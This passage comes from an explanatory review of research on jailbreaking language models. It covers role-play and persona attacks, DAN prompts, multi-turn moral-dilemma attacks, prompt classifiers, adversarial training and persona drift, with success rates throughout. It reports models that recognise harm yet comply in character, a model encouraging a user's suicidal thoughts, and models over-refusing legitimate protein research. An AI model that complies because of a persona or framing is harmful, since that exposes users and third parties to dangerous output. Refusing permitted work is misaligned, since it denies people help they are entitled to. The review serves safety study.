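Deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method, trains a model to reason about written safety policies before it answers. Early results showed fewer harmful responses and also fewer refusals of legitimate requests. Millière takes this as support for his argument, because the method targets reasoning about norms. A sceptic could reply that the method still relies on examples and rewards, so shallowness may be a matter of degree that better training can reduce. FAR.AI's 2026 tests, in which two of four leading models resisted every attack, fit the sceptic's view somewhat better, though they don't show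 how the developers achieved this.

### Does a repair for one family protect against another?

The most direct evidence comes from Claude v1.3, which resisted almost all role-play. But for each of the 32 harmful prompts, at least one of the other attacks that Wei and colleagues tried succeeded. This evidence covers one model from 2023, and nobody outside Anthropic knows exactly what its training contained.

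Developers can also screen prompts with a separate classifier. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested whether such classifiers work on unfamiliar material. He combined 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47 percent of them malicious. The prompts included plain harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections, along with ordinary questions and emails. His classifiers used a language model's internal activity as it processed each prompt.

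Researchers usually test a classifier with cross-validation. They split the pooled prompts into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the test set. Prompts from the same dataset therefore appear in both training and testing. Fomin compared this with a leave-one-dataset-out test, which excludes the test dataset from training. He measured performance by AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen malicious prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

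Classifiers based on each of four language models had an AUC of at least 0.996 under cross-validation. The AUC fell to between 0.829 and 0.920 when whole datasets were held out, so cross-validation, the usual test, overstated performance by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. Results for single datasets varied even more. The classifier based on Llama 3.1 8B detected 98.9 percent of one set of attacks on AI agents, while the one based on Qwen 3.5 2B detected none of them.

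Part of the problem may be that eleven of the datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts. A classifier could score well on them by recognising the dataset, and a separate program could identify a prompt's dataset 96.6 percent of the time. Removing the most obvious dataset-specific features barely changed the results, so Fomin does not claim that this causes the whole gap. None of the seven standard remedies he tried closed it.

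Fomin's main comparison holds out datasets, and one dataset can contain several families of attack, so the gap does not measure how well a defence against role-play works against obfuscation. His comparison of commercial tools comes a little closer to measuring this. LlamaGuard, a safety classifier from Meta, caught 97.4 percent of plain harmful requests but only 28.9 percent of jailbreaks. Fomin works for the security company Zenity, and he did not test attackers who adapt to the classifier.

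Adversarial training tries to repair the target model itself. A program alters each training example to make a harmful response as likely as possible, and developers then train the model to refuse the altered version. Let L be the loss, which is high when the model tends to give the harmful response y, and let δ be a small change to the model's internal representation of prompt x. The aim is to find parameters θ that minimise:

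average over (x, y) of [the largest value of L(x + δ, y; θ) over all allowed δ]

Hu and colleagues argue that researchers have concentrated on finding the worst perturbation, δ, and neglected the choice of training prompts, x. If those prompts cover too little of natural language, a model can resist an elaborate attack and still fail to refuse when someone translates the request or changes its tense. Their method uses another language model to write many varied prompts for each harmful behaviour, then trains the target model adversarially on them.

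A theorem also shows that if the loss never exceeds M, and the generated prompts differ from real ones by at most ε on average, the risk measured on generated prompts is within 2Mε of the true risk. This guarantee is useful only if ε is small, which the theorem does not establish.

Hu and colleagues tested the method on 100 harmful behaviours with five kinds of attack. They counted a behaviour as a failure if any attack succeeded. They also used the XSTest benchmark to measure how often each model answered harmless requests that resemble unsafe ones.

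| Training | Llama 3 8B: ASR, any attack | Llama 3 8B: harmless requests answered | Qwen 2.5 14B: ASR, any attack | Qwen 2.5 14B: harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 100% | 66.0% | 100% | 74.8% |
| Standard adversarial training | 88% | 46.4% | 93% | 54.4% |
| Training on a mix of attacks (MixAT) | 77% | 45.6% | 75% | 38.8% |
| Hu and colleagues' method | 36% | 46.4% | 18% | 46.4% |

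Training a model to resist some attacks can leave it open to others. After standard adversarial training, four of the five attacks on Llama 3 8B succeeded at most 13 percent of the time, but the fifth, which used prompts written by another language model, succeeded 88 percent of the time. Training on generated prompts without the worst-case step lowered that attack's success rate to 23 percent, but an attack based on random alterations then reached 88 percent. The model needed both kinds of training to resist both attacks.

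The comparison favours the new method because its training prompts came from the same kind of generator as the attack that defeated the older methods. Part of the gain therefore comes from practice on similar material. None of the five attacks fits neatly into one of the four families. The study supports broader training data as a defence, but whether training on role-play and obfuscation, for example, would protect against incrementalisation remains untested.

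### The cost in harmless requests

A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero but is useless. Testers therefore have to measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, alongside the ASR. Wei and colleagues included a harmless control prompt in their tests, and Claude v1.3 refused it when it was placed in a role-play attack. Some of the model's apparent resistance to role-play attacks therefore came from refusing the format regardless of the request.

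Adversarial training also made models refuse more harmless requests. With Hu and colleagues' method, the share of harmless XSTest requests that the models answered fell by about 20 percentage points on Llama 3 8B and 28 on Qwen 2.5 14B. The older methods caused comparable drops and gave much less protection. General knowledge scores hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those would miss the problem. XSTest deliberately uses prompts that look dangerous, so the drop in everyday use is probably smaller. Developers can adjust the trade-off between robustness and answering harmless requests. At settings that kept the share answered close to the original model's, the new method was still about as robust as the older ones.

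Classifiers can also flag harmless text. At its default setting, Fomin's classifier for Llama 3.1 8B flagged 6.8 percent of harmless prompts overall, and 17.4 percent of ordinary business emails from the Enron collection when it had not been trained on them. A stricter threshold lowered the overall rate to 3.7 percent, but it also reduced the share of jailbreaks caught from 71.2 to 59.5 percent.

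When attacks are rare, even a 3.7 percent false-positive rate means that most flagged messages are harmless. Suppose a service receives a million messages, of which 1,000 are jailbreaks. At the stricter setting, the classifier would catch about 595 jailbreaks and flag nearly 37,000 harmless messages, or about 62 false alarms for every attack caught.

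## How far does role-play weaken refusal?

Role-play can weaken or strengthen refusal, depending largely on the character. Qin and colleagues gave harmful requests to eight models playing villains, and the attack success rate averaged 63 percent. It averaged 16 percent when the same models played moral heroes, compared with 40 percent without a persona.

### Persona, scene and claimed identity

A persona changes the voice the model must answer in. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes the ordinary chatbot as a character too, a helpful and harmless assistant that the model learns to play after pre-training. A new persona competes with the assistant character, so staying in the new role can conflict with refusing.

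Personas affect not only refusal but also whether models disclose that they are AI. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025), models acknowledged being an AI in over 99 percent of responses without a professional role and 36.2 percent with one. For some models, the disclosure rate was at least 55 percentage points higher as a financial adviser than as a neurosurgeon.

In a fictional scene, the model writes as the author. It can narrate a crime without speaking as the criminal, but it has to decide how much working detail the story needs. A user can instead claim a professional identity, which doesn't change the voice or genre of the response. The claim is a reason to think that the user has a legitimate purpose, but the model usually can't check it. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026), ChatGPT, Claude, Qwen and Mistral all initially rejected an unsupported claim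 that the user was their developer.

Most of the experiments below give the model a persona, often inside a scene. There is much less evidence on professional claims, and the success rates for personas can't substitute for it.

### Why not refuse all role-play?

Many requests that involve a persona, a story or a professional claim are legitimate. Novelists write about crime, and companies deploy models as tutors, support agents and game characters. Training a model to refuse all such requests would block these uses, and it would also rule out the heroic personas that made models safer in Qin and colleagues' tests.

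The harm that refusals do to professionals is easier to measure. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the same 141 research prompts about protein design. The prompts came in sets of three that shared a task but differed in the target protein: a harmless human one, one from a dangerous pathogen, and one from a toxin or an organism under strict controls. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 percent across the models. In an automated research pipeline, a single refusal can stop all the later steps.

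Grok 4.20 was the best at separating the riskier prompts from the harmless ones but ranked only seventh by overall refusal rate, so more refusal did not mean better judgement. When Weidener and colleagues varied the system prompt for a subset of 36 prompts, refusal rates moved by at most 6.7 percentage points for two Anthropic models and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for three models from other companies. Users don't write the system prompt, so this isn't direct evidence about claims that they make, but it suggests that, for some models, a few words of context can outweigh the content of a request.

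### Moral disengagement

Bandura's theory of moral disengagement lists eight ways in which people who do harm get around their own standards and still think of themselves as moral:

- moral justification: the harm serves a higher purpose
- euphemistic labelling: a milder name hides what the act is
- advantageous comparison: something else is worse
- displacement of responsibility: an authority is responsible
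- diffusion of responsibility: a whole group shares the blame
- disregard of consequences: the harm is small or doesn't count
- dehumanisation: the victims are less than human
- attribution of blame: the victims brought it on themselves

Qin and colleagues use these as labels for patterns in the text that models write before they answer, and do not claim that models have a conscience to disengage. In their benchmark, they also redefine the most important label, "moral justification", as an argument that the model must comply to stay faithful to its character. Loyalty to a role is not a higher moral purpose, so a high rate of this label does not show that moral arguments persuade models.

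### What happened when models played heroes and villains

The benchmark, MD-Trace, has 80 personas in four groups of 20: moral paragons such as Superman, flawed-but-good characters such as Sherlock Holmes, egoists such as Han Solo, and villains such as Voldemort. The researchers matched each persona with five harmful tasks from a pool of 60, which gave 400 cases. They tested each task alone, with a persona, and rewritten as a scene that suited the persona. GPT-4o-mini judged the responses, and its judgments agreed well with human labels on a sample of 200, although two of the study's authors supplied those labels.

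The table gives the ASR in percent. The last four columns combine the persona with the rewritten scene.

| Model | Task alone | Paragon | Flawed but good | Egoist | Villain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.6 | 21.0 | 33.0 | 84.8 | 86.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 46.1 | 16.0 | 27.0 | 78.0 | 83.8 |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro Character | 61.8 | 25.0 | 36.0 | 63.3 | 76.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.7 | 18.5 | 35.4 | 76.1 | 57.4 |
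| Qwen3 32B | 57.9 | 16.0 | 27.0 | 83.7 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 48.7 | 14.0 | 27.3 | 70.7 | 73.5 |
| CoSER 8B | 3.9 | 12.0 | 17.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 10.5 | 8.1 | 3.1 | 15.0 | 4.0 |

Paragon personas lowered the attack success rate on seven of the eight models. The average rate rose most between flawed heroes and egoists, from 26 to 64 percent. Villains averaged no higher than egoists, so a character who breaks rules for personal gain seems to be enough to weaken refusal.

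On some models, the persona accounted for most of the increase in attack success rate. A villain persona alone raised the rate on DeepSeek V3.2 from 46 to 75 percent, and adding a scene raised it another nine points. On Qwen3 32B, the persona raised the rate from 58 to 90 percent, and adding a scene lowered it slightly. By contrast, CoSER 8B, a model built for role-play, complied with 3 percent of requests when given only a villain persona, but with 40 percent when also given a scene.

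The tasks come from a collection of persuasive prompts that use tactics such as logical appeals and pressure from authority. This probably explains why several models complied with about half of them at baseline, before any role-play began. The results therefore measure role-play combined with persuasion, and plainer requests might give lower compliance rates throughout.

Villains might also have received easier tasks than heroes. To check this, the researchers ran both sets of tasks on Qwen3 32B without a persona and found an ASR of 60 percent for each. They also swapped the sets. Paragons stayed at 18 percent on the villains' tasks, and villains scored 59 percent on either set. The gap between heroes and villains therefore comes from the persona. However, the villains' 59 percent is almost the same as the 60 percent without a persona, and far below their 86 percent in the main results.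 Qin and colleagues treat the swap as a separate check and advise against merging the figures, but the difference between 59 and 86 percent makes the size of the villain effect uncertain.

### Knowing but doing

Qin and colleagues argue that models in role-play often recognise that a request is harmful and comply anyway, a pattern they call "knowing but doing". They examined the written reasoning of four models playing villains. The reasoning noted a risk in 69 percent of cases on average and cited the need to stay in character in 73 percent. Only 4.5 percent of cases included the argument that the harm didn't matter because the setting was fictional.

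The paper's introduction gives a higher figure, with an appeal to character following recognition of harm in 92 percent of successful villain attacks. That matches the rate of appeals to character on Qwen3 32B alone, but Qwen3 32B recognised a risk in only 66 percent of all its villain cases. If both rates cover the same cases, between 58 and 66 percent of them contained both patterns, so "knowing but doing" would still be common on that model.

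GPT-OSS 20B shows that recognising a risk can also lead to refusal. It noted a risk in 93 percent of cases, appealed to its character in 17 percent and complied in 4 percent. It also kept to its assigned role poorly, so its safety came partly from abandoning the role-play.

It is harder to establish whether the appeal to character causes compliance. A separate judge that read only the reasoning predicted with 93.5 percent accuracy whether the model would comply, but the model could have been justifying a response it was already likely to give. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same jump between flawed heroes and egoists without producing visible reasoning in these tests. The effect therefore doesn't require written justification, though something similar may happen inside the model.

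### Teaching a model to refuse in character

Qin and colleagues based a defence, MD-Shield, on this diagnosis. They had GPT-4 rewrite cases in which a model had complied, turning them into examples of good refusals. In each, the model separates real-world harm from harm that exists only in the story, rejects the idea that its character obliges it to comply, and refuses in the character's own voice. For example, a thief might refuse out of professional pride. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on 180 of these examples, along with some harmless role-play to preserve its ability to play characters.

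The defence cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 25.8 to 8.6 percent on new MD-Trace cases. The drop was much smaller on personas not used in training, from 7.8 to 4.4 percent, because the original model already did well on them. The defence also lowered the ASR on outside benchmarks, for example from 40.7 to 6.0 percent on persuasive prompts without MD-Trace's personas.

RealSafe-R1, which its developers trained on 15,000 examples of reasoning about safety, had a lower ASR than MD-Shield on four of the five tests. MD-Shield's advantage is that it stays in role. On the role-play part of the SORRY-Bench benchmark, it had an ASR of 2.3 percent and a role-fidelity score of 0.91 out of 1. STAR-1, another safety-trained model, had almost the same ASR but a fidelity score of 0.43, because it tended to give generic refusals. That matters for a game or a companion app, where a generic refusal breaks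 the product. The tests used only single messages and did not measure how often MD-Shield refuses harmless fiction.

### When the role contains the safety rules

In MD-Trace, the danger comes from a model playing its role too well. Many commercial agents are instead at risk when they leave their role, because the role includes their restrictions. For example, a healthcare assistant may have instructions never to diagnose, and a user who gets it to drop its role also removes that protection.

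*Adversarial Stress Testing of Role-Playing Language Agents using Multi-Agent Evaluation* (Shouqi, Nazly and colleagues, 2026) tested three such roles in ten-turn conversations. One copy of Llama 3.3 70B played the role and another played the attacker, then a judging program scored the whole conversation. In the baseline condition, the attacker only tried to override the role. In the full condition, it could also use tactics such as emotional pressure, challenges to the agent's authority and contradictions.

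Each measure runs from 0 to 1. Role fidelity combines how well the model follows the role's rules, how much it uses the role's vocabulary, and whether it avoids phrases that abandon the role. Drift is the fall in role-related vocabulary between the first and second halves of the conversation. Ethical deviation is the number of broken rules, adjusted for the number of responses and rules. Each cell shows the baseline score followed by the score in the full condition.

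| Role | Role fidelity | Drift | Ethical deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare assistant | 0.742 → 0.531 | 0.118 → 0.312 | 0.094 → 0.287 |
| Customer support agent | 0.783 → 0.612 | 0.097 → 0.274 | 0.071 → 0.231 |
| Financial adviser | 0.761 → 0.574 | 0.112 → 0.298 | 0.083 → 0.264 |

The healthcare assistant did worst on every measure. Over ten responses and four rules, its ethical deviation of 0.287 corresponds to nearly six detected violations per conversation, compared with about two in the baseline. Some of its responses came close to a diagnosis after repeated emotional appeals. Under pressure, the financial adviser implied that returns were guaranteed, which its rules prohibited. Shouqi and colleagues suggest that the customer support agent held up better because its rules were more concrete. The attacks may also not have been equally hard, since they list four tactics for the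 healthcare assistant and three for each of the other roles.

Agents usually abandoned their role after turn five. Ethical violations were rare in the first three turns and much more common after turn six. This timing is partly due to the study's design, because the attacker favoured easier tactics in turns one to three and gained access to harder ones later. The study therefore can't separate the effect of a long conversation from that of stronger attacks.

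The scoring is also limited by its reliance on keywords, since an agent that comforts a distressed user may use fewer medical terms without leaving its role. The program's role-fidelity scores correlated well with those of three human experts, however (0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation). GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku did somewhat better than Llama as healthcare assistants, with ethical deviation scores of 0.243 and 0.219, but all three models are now old.

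### Do the stock personas of 2023 still work?

The best-known role-play attacks are the "Do Anything Now" prompts, which told ChatGPT to act as a system without restrictions. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts that people shared online between December 2022 and December 2023, and identified 1,405 as jailbreaks. Most of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks posted only once, but 28 kept improving theirs for more than 100 days.

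Five of the prompts reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 95 percent on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for over 240 days. The test questions covered 13 topics that OpenAI's policy restricted, including legal opinions and political lobbying as well as malware and hate speech, so a high ASR doesn't mean the prompts were equally good at eliciting dangerous material.

OpenAI's November 2023 update reduced the attack success rate to below 10 percent for about 71 percent of the prompts. Modestly rewording the strongest prompts restored much of their effect, so the update had apparently blocked familiar wording more successfully than the underlying technique.

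Later results on open models vary widely. When Qin and colleagues ran prompts from this collection on Qwen3 8B, a small model from 2025, the attack success rate was 14.2 percent. The same model had complied with 73.5 percent of requests when it played a villain in a matching scene. The two tests used different requests, but the contrast suggests a tailored persona is more effective than a stock one.

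Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, tested Qwen3 32B with a stock persona from an older study. The model gave clear and useful help with 51.1 percent of the harmful requests, averaged over nine languages. The researchers translated both the persona and the requests. Translation into a less common language can weaken refusal without any role-play, so the 51.1 percent reflects language as well as persona.

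Lu and colleagues provide a clearer comparison. They gave three open models harmful questions, both alone and with personas chosen because they seemed likely to comply, such as an extremist who favours violence. With the personas, 65.3 to 88.5 percent of responses were harmful, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 percent without them. Lu and colleagues note that none of the three was a frontier model. Gemini 3 Flash, from December 2025, is the most recent commercial model with a high rate in these studies, and the personas it played were not stock ones. No published test appears to have run the 2023 prompts on the leading models of late 2026, so it is unknown whether they still work on those models.

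### Persona drift inside models

A model can also leave its role gradually without being instructed to, which researchers call persona drift. It may drift away from its default assistant character or lose a persona that someone has assigned.

Lu and colleagues looked for the first kind in the models' internal activity. They had each model answer the same questions, both as itself and as 275 characters, including lawyers and ghosts, and recorded the activity as lists of numbers. They then subtracted the characters' average from the default assistant's average and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. Responses further along this axis are more like the default assistant's.

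They then used other models to simulate users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The target models stayed close to the assistant persona when they helped with code or writing, but drifted from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. In one simulated case, Llama 3.3 70B ended up encouraging a distressed user's suicidal thoughts, although nobody had asked it to play a harmful character.

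Distance from the assistant only partly explains harmful answers. In a separate test, Qwen3 32B answered an ordinary question in character and then received a harmful one. Its position on the axis after the first answer correlated moderately with harmful answers to the second question. Angels and demons were about equally far from the assistant, but demons gave more harmful answers. This fits the MD-Trace results, in which the character's morality mattered more than the presence of a persona.

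Models can also drift back out of a persona, which can weaken a persona attack. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites earlier work in which models lost much of an assigned role within eight rounds. One proposed cause is that the original instruction carries less weight as the conversation grows. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), sarcastic personas became less hostile over long conversations and cold ones became warmer, as the models returned to their default style. Lu and colleagues saw a similar return when Qwen3 32B played a dealer in inside information. After a series of ordinary how-to questions, the model's internal activity moved back towards its assistant persona, and it refused the next harmful request about half the time.

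### Keeping a model in its default role

Lu and colleagues tried to prevent harmful drift with a method called activation capping. Let h be the model's internal activity at one layer, v the direction of the Assistant Axis, and ⟨h, v⟩ the position of h along that axis. The method sets a minimum position τ and replaces h with:

h + max(τ − ⟨h, v⟩, 0) × v

The method acts only when the activity falls below the minimum, τ, in which case it raises it to τ and leaves the rest of the activity alone. On Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, capping several layers at once reduced harmful responses to persona attacks by nearly 60 percent, with no overall loss on four tests of general ability. This is a large improvement, but if 80 percent of attacks had succeeded before, about 32 percent would still succeed.

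A minimum that suits English may not suit other languages. Yoo and colleagues measured the axis in 31 languages on Qwen3 32B, and the model's ordinary state lay above the English minimum only in English. In the other 30, capping would alter the model's activity even when nobody had tried to change its persona, and the change would be largest in languages with little training text. Pushing the model towards the assistant still reduced harmful help from 51.1 to 22.9 percent across the nine languages in their attack test. The researchers used machine translation and did not have people check it.

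Capping also requires access to the model's internal activity, which users of commercial systems don't have. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy that works through ordinary messages. They asked 23 models unrelated questions, such as which programming language they liked best, at different points in a long programming session. A fresh model would typically deny having preferences, but many models answered more personally after the session. For 17 of the 23, the score for sounding like the standard assistant fell by at least 0.3 on a three-point scale. The change usually appeared early and did not build up steadily.

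This seems to conflict with Lu and colleagues' finding that coding conversations cause little drift, but the two studies measure different things. Ding and colleagues scored the style of answers, and a test that adjusted one internal direction did not reproduce the change. A stated preference for Python or a warmer tone is not evidence that a model would help with a crime.

One short exchange reminding the model of its role brought its style close to normal in nearly all the models. A placebo exchange without the reminder restored compliance with formatting instructions equally well, so part of the benefit may come from any clear interruption. Measured drift also depended on which model judged it, and in a larger test of 57 sessions, judges disagreed about whether average drift was positive or negative. In a September 2026 extension, Claude Opus 5 drifted the most, followed by Claude Fable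 5.1, while GPT-6 hardly drifted.

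## Does moral licensing work on language models?

Moral licensing is a claim about people, and a large audit failed to reproduce most of the original findings. The most direct experiment on language models found that a record of good deeds made a good choice more likely, which is the opposite of moral licensing. However, that experiment measured everyday decisions rather than refusals. Red-teaming studies have mostly tested moral justification instead of moral licensing.

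### The effect in people

In 2001, the psychologists Benoît Monin and Dale Miller found that people who had just picked a Black applicant for one job were more likely to recommend a White applicant for another. They saw a similar pattern with gender. In *Moral Licensing*, Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues describe how other researchers extended the idea. In one study, people who bought environmentally friendly products later cheated more and gave less. In another, people who imagined doing community service became more willing to choose a luxury. One experiment found that having a close friend choose a minority candidate had the same effect as choosing one oneself.

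Psychologists explain the effect in two ways. On the credits account, good deeds earn a person moral credit, so they feel entitled to a later act that they know is bad. On the credentials account, a good record changes how the later act looks. Someone who has just chosen a Black applicant can see a later preference for a White one as a judgement of merit rather than prejudice. The credentials account is easier to apply to a language model, because a model could interpret an ambiguous act more charitably without keeping track of moral credit.

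Good conduct can also lead to more good conduct, which psychologists call moral consistency. Researchers have suggested that good deeds may produce licensing when they are recent, concrete or require little sacrifice, and consistency when they are distant, abstract or require more sacrifice. Donnelly and colleagues consider these conditions poorly understood. A theory that allows either result is hard to test unless it predicts which one will occur.

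The usual measure of the effect is Cohen's d:

d = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ standard deviation

A 2015 meta-analysis by Blanken and colleagues estimated the effect size of moral licensing at d = 0.31. If behaviour follows a bell curve, a random person with a good record would behave worse than a random person without one about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if a good record had no effect. But a meta-analysis can only combine reported results, so this average will be too high if researchers publish successes more often than failures. Many Labs 3, a large replication project, reproduced Monin and Miller's finding, but with a smaller effect.

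Donnelly and colleagues tried to avoid this bias by choosing studies at random from the literature and repeating them. They registered their methods beforehand and used samples 2.5 times the size of the originals. Of the 25 original findings, 73 percent showed licensing, 4 percent showed consistency and 24 percent showed no reliable effect. In the replications, two findings (8 percent) showed licensing, one of them only marginally significant, while 20 percent showed consistency and 72 percent showed no reliable effect.

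The original studies were also too small. The median study had a 58.6 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size it reported, and only an 11.1 percent chance of detecting one of the size found in the replication. Licensing may therefore be real but weaker than psychologists thought, or many of the original findings may have been false positives. The replications were all run online, and some materials, such as statements about race from 2011, may have changed in meaning. Even so, the human evidence is too weak to be a strong reason to expect licensing in language models.

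### Whose good record could license a model?

In most of the human experiments, the same person does the good deed and later misbehaves. A conversation with a language model contains at least three possible records of good deeds.

A user could describe their own honesty or charity work before making a harmful request. If the model then complies more often, it may have inferred from a story it can't check that the user's intentions are good. That would be a mistake about evidence rather than licensing in the strict sense, because the good record belongs to the user, while the model decides whether to comply.

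The model's own earlier conduct is a closer match to the human experiments. A model might refuse several harmful requests, or help with a good cause, and then receive a harmful request in the same conversation. If moral licensing applies to models, the earlier good conduct should make the model more likely to comply.

The record could also belong to a character that the prompt tells the model to play. Researchers appear to have tested only this one of the three directly. A model playing a character with a good past hasn't done those good things itself, so this is an imperfect substitute for testing the effect of the model's own record.

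### MoralLedger

*Echoes of Deeds* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026) introduced MoralLedger, a benchmark that gives a model a character with a past and asks it to make that character's next decision. In one item, the model plays Alex, whose utility company has credited him with €30 by mistake. The model can return all, half or none of the money. The prompt also mentions something unrelated to the bill that Alex did the week before.

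The benchmark contains 120 history blocks, each with one good, one neutral and one bad piece of past behaviour. La Cava and Tagarelli drew these 360 items from an existing collection, using only those on which at least 80 percent of human labellers agreed. They also used GPT-5.6 Sol to help write 120 decision contexts about helping others, fairness, honesty and duty. They matched each history block with three contexts, which gave 360 pairs. Each pair appears once with each kind of history, making 1,080 test cases, or tuples.

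The model answers with a letter. La Cava and Tagarelli recorded the probability of each letter, which reveals shifts too small to change the answer. They also rotated the letters among the options, so that a model's preference for a particular letter would cancel out. They then calculated:

effect of a good history = average of [P(moral choice | good history) − P(moral choice | neutral history)]

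A negative value indicates licensing and a positive value indicates consistency. If the character has a history of wrongdoing, a positive value would instead indicate compensation, in which the character makes up for it.

The table gives the effects in percentage points for eight open models, measured on 120 pairs reserved for testing. The brackets contain 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Model | Good history | Bad history |
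|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.2 [+0.1, +6.6] | −2.2 [−6.2, +2.0] |
| Gemma 2 9B | +9.7 [+2.6, +17.8] | −5.6 [−13.8, +1.5] |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +3.3 [+1.2, +5.7] | −1.9 [−4.4, +0.1] |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +4.1 [+0.9, +7.6] | −1.0 [−4.0, +1.7] |
| OLMo 2 1B | +0.3 [−0.1, +0.6] | +0.1 [−0.2, +0.5] |
| OLMo 2 7B | +0.9 [−0.4, +2.4] | −1.5 [−3.3, 0.0] |
| Ministral 8B | +1.8 [+0.6, +3.0] | +0.9 [−0.1, +2.0] |
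| Qwen 2.5 7B | +3.8 [−2.0, +10.1] | −0.5 [−7.0, +5.6] |

A good history made the moral choice more likely on all eight models, and the effect was statistically significant on five. None showed licensing. However, the models all faced the same test cases, and some come from the same family, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among eight independent experiments would be. The intervals for Qwen and the two OLMo models also include a small licensing effect.

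Bad histories had no statistically significant effect on these probabilities. La Cava and Tagarelli describe Ministral's response to them as compensation, but the interval for that effect includes zero.

They also gave models three past events at once and varied how many were good. On five of the eight models, the moral choice became steadily more likely as the number of good deeds rose. The credits account predicts the opposite, because more good deeds should leave more credit for acting badly.

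### Good character or a good story?

Consistency could arise because a model infers Alex's character and acts on that inference. Or, more simply, mentioning one good deed may make another a more likely continuation of the text, whoever performed the first.

To separate these explanations, La Cava and Tagarelli attributed the good deed to a named person other than Alex. This reliably weakened the effect on four models, so it matters to some extent whose deed it was. But on three models, the other person's good deed still made Alex's moral choice more likely. Gemma 2 9B showed the largest original effect, and about 56 percent of that effect remained, measured in log odds.

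Another comparison replaced the good deed with a pleasant event with no moral content. The good deed had a reliably larger effect than the pleasant event on only two of the eight models. For the other six, the experiment can't clearly separate a response to moral conduct from a response to any favourable news about Alex.

### Steering a model with a moral history

La Cava and Tagarelli then looked for the effect inside the models. They averaged the difference between a model's internal activity after good histories and after neutral ones. This gave them a direction they could add to or subtract from the activity while the model read a prompt with a neutral history.

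The change was about 10 percent of the activity's usual magnitude. Adding the direction raised the probability of the moral choice by up to 17.1 percentage points (on Gemma 2 2B), and subtracting it lowered the probability by up to 16.4 points (on Gemma 2 9B). On seven of the eight models, adding the direction had a larger effect than putting a good deed in the prompt, though the difference in probability was statistically significant on only four. Average scores on tests of general ability fell by about 1 percent, roughly as much as with random directions of the same size.

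What the direction represents is less clear. For six of the models, the researchers took it from the end of the prompt, after the model had read the decision and its options, so the activity may partly reflect a leaning towards the moral option as well as a memory of the good deed. The direction does seem to be more than a response to good news, because in 14 of 16 comparisons it affected the probability more than a direction based on pleasant events without moral content.

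The steering result doesn't show licensing either. Under licensing, a good history would make a moral choice less likely, but these models chose less morally when the researchers subtracted the direction associated with a good history. A red team that can only send messages also can't use steering or activation capping.

All eight models are small, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. A bigger limitation is that MoralLedger doesn't measure refusal. Keeping €30 is a minor act of selfishness by a fictional character, and the model chooses from a fixed list instead of answering a user who asks for something forbidden. If consistency carries over to refusal, a character with a good past should refuse more often, which would fit the low attack success rates that Qin and colleagues found for heroic personas. We still wouldn't know how a model responds to a user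 who claims a good past.

### Moral justification under attack

Red-teaming studies more often test moral justification, an argument that even a user with a terrible record could make.

Chua, Thai and colleagues (2025), in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, tested moral justification with TRIAL, an automated method that places harmful requests within ethical dilemmas over several turns. They presented the peer-reviewed version at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026. The table compares TRIAL's attack success rate (ASR) with the highest rate among eight other attacks on the same model.

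| Model | TRIAL | Best of eight other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Plus | 87% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 76% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 49% |
| Vicuna 13B | 52% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 39% |
| GPT-4 | 34% | 42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23% | 63% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 14% | 37% |

TRIAL beat all eight alternatives on four of the models, which is a strong result, since few methods would beat eight rivals on every model. Its success rate ranged from 14 to 87 percent, which shows that a model's ability to discuss ethics does not inevitably make it susceptible. Chua and colleagues likewise take Claude's low rate as a sign that good safety training can help. But Claude was more vulnerable to two other conversational attacks than to TRIAL. All of these models are now old.

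GLM-4-Plus may have had the highest rate partly because it also wrote the attacks. The researchers used only this one attacker and did little to optimise it, so they consider their figures a probable lower bound.

In a further test on three models, Chua and colleagues based the dilemmas on four ethical theories: utilitarianism, which judges acts by their consequences; deontology, which judges them by duties; virtue ethics, which focuses on character; and care ethics, which focuses on relationships. The average success rate was between 63 and 68 percent for every theory. They conclude that the weakness comes from moral reasoning in general rather than from one kind of argument. The rates could also be similar because of features that all the versions share, such as the dilemma format and the pressure of a long conversation.

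Some of TRIAL's success may come from commitment built over several turns, which is a form of incrementalisation, rather than from its moral argument. A control conversation of the same length without the moral argument could separate the two effects. The comparison with eight other attacks doesn't separate them, because those attacks differ from TRIAL in many ways at once. The contribution of the moral argument alone is therefore unknown.

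### Discussing ethics without helping

Companies can't simply train models to avoid moral dilemmas, because philosophy students and doctors have good reasons to discuss them. Chua and colleagues also found that harmful and harmless dilemmas look similar inside Llama 3.1 8B. The model's early layers reacted to harmful dilemmas much as they did to plain harmful requests, but this signal weakened in the middle layers, where the harmful and harmless dilemmas overlapped. A defence that relies on those middle layers would either miss attacks or block legitimate questions.

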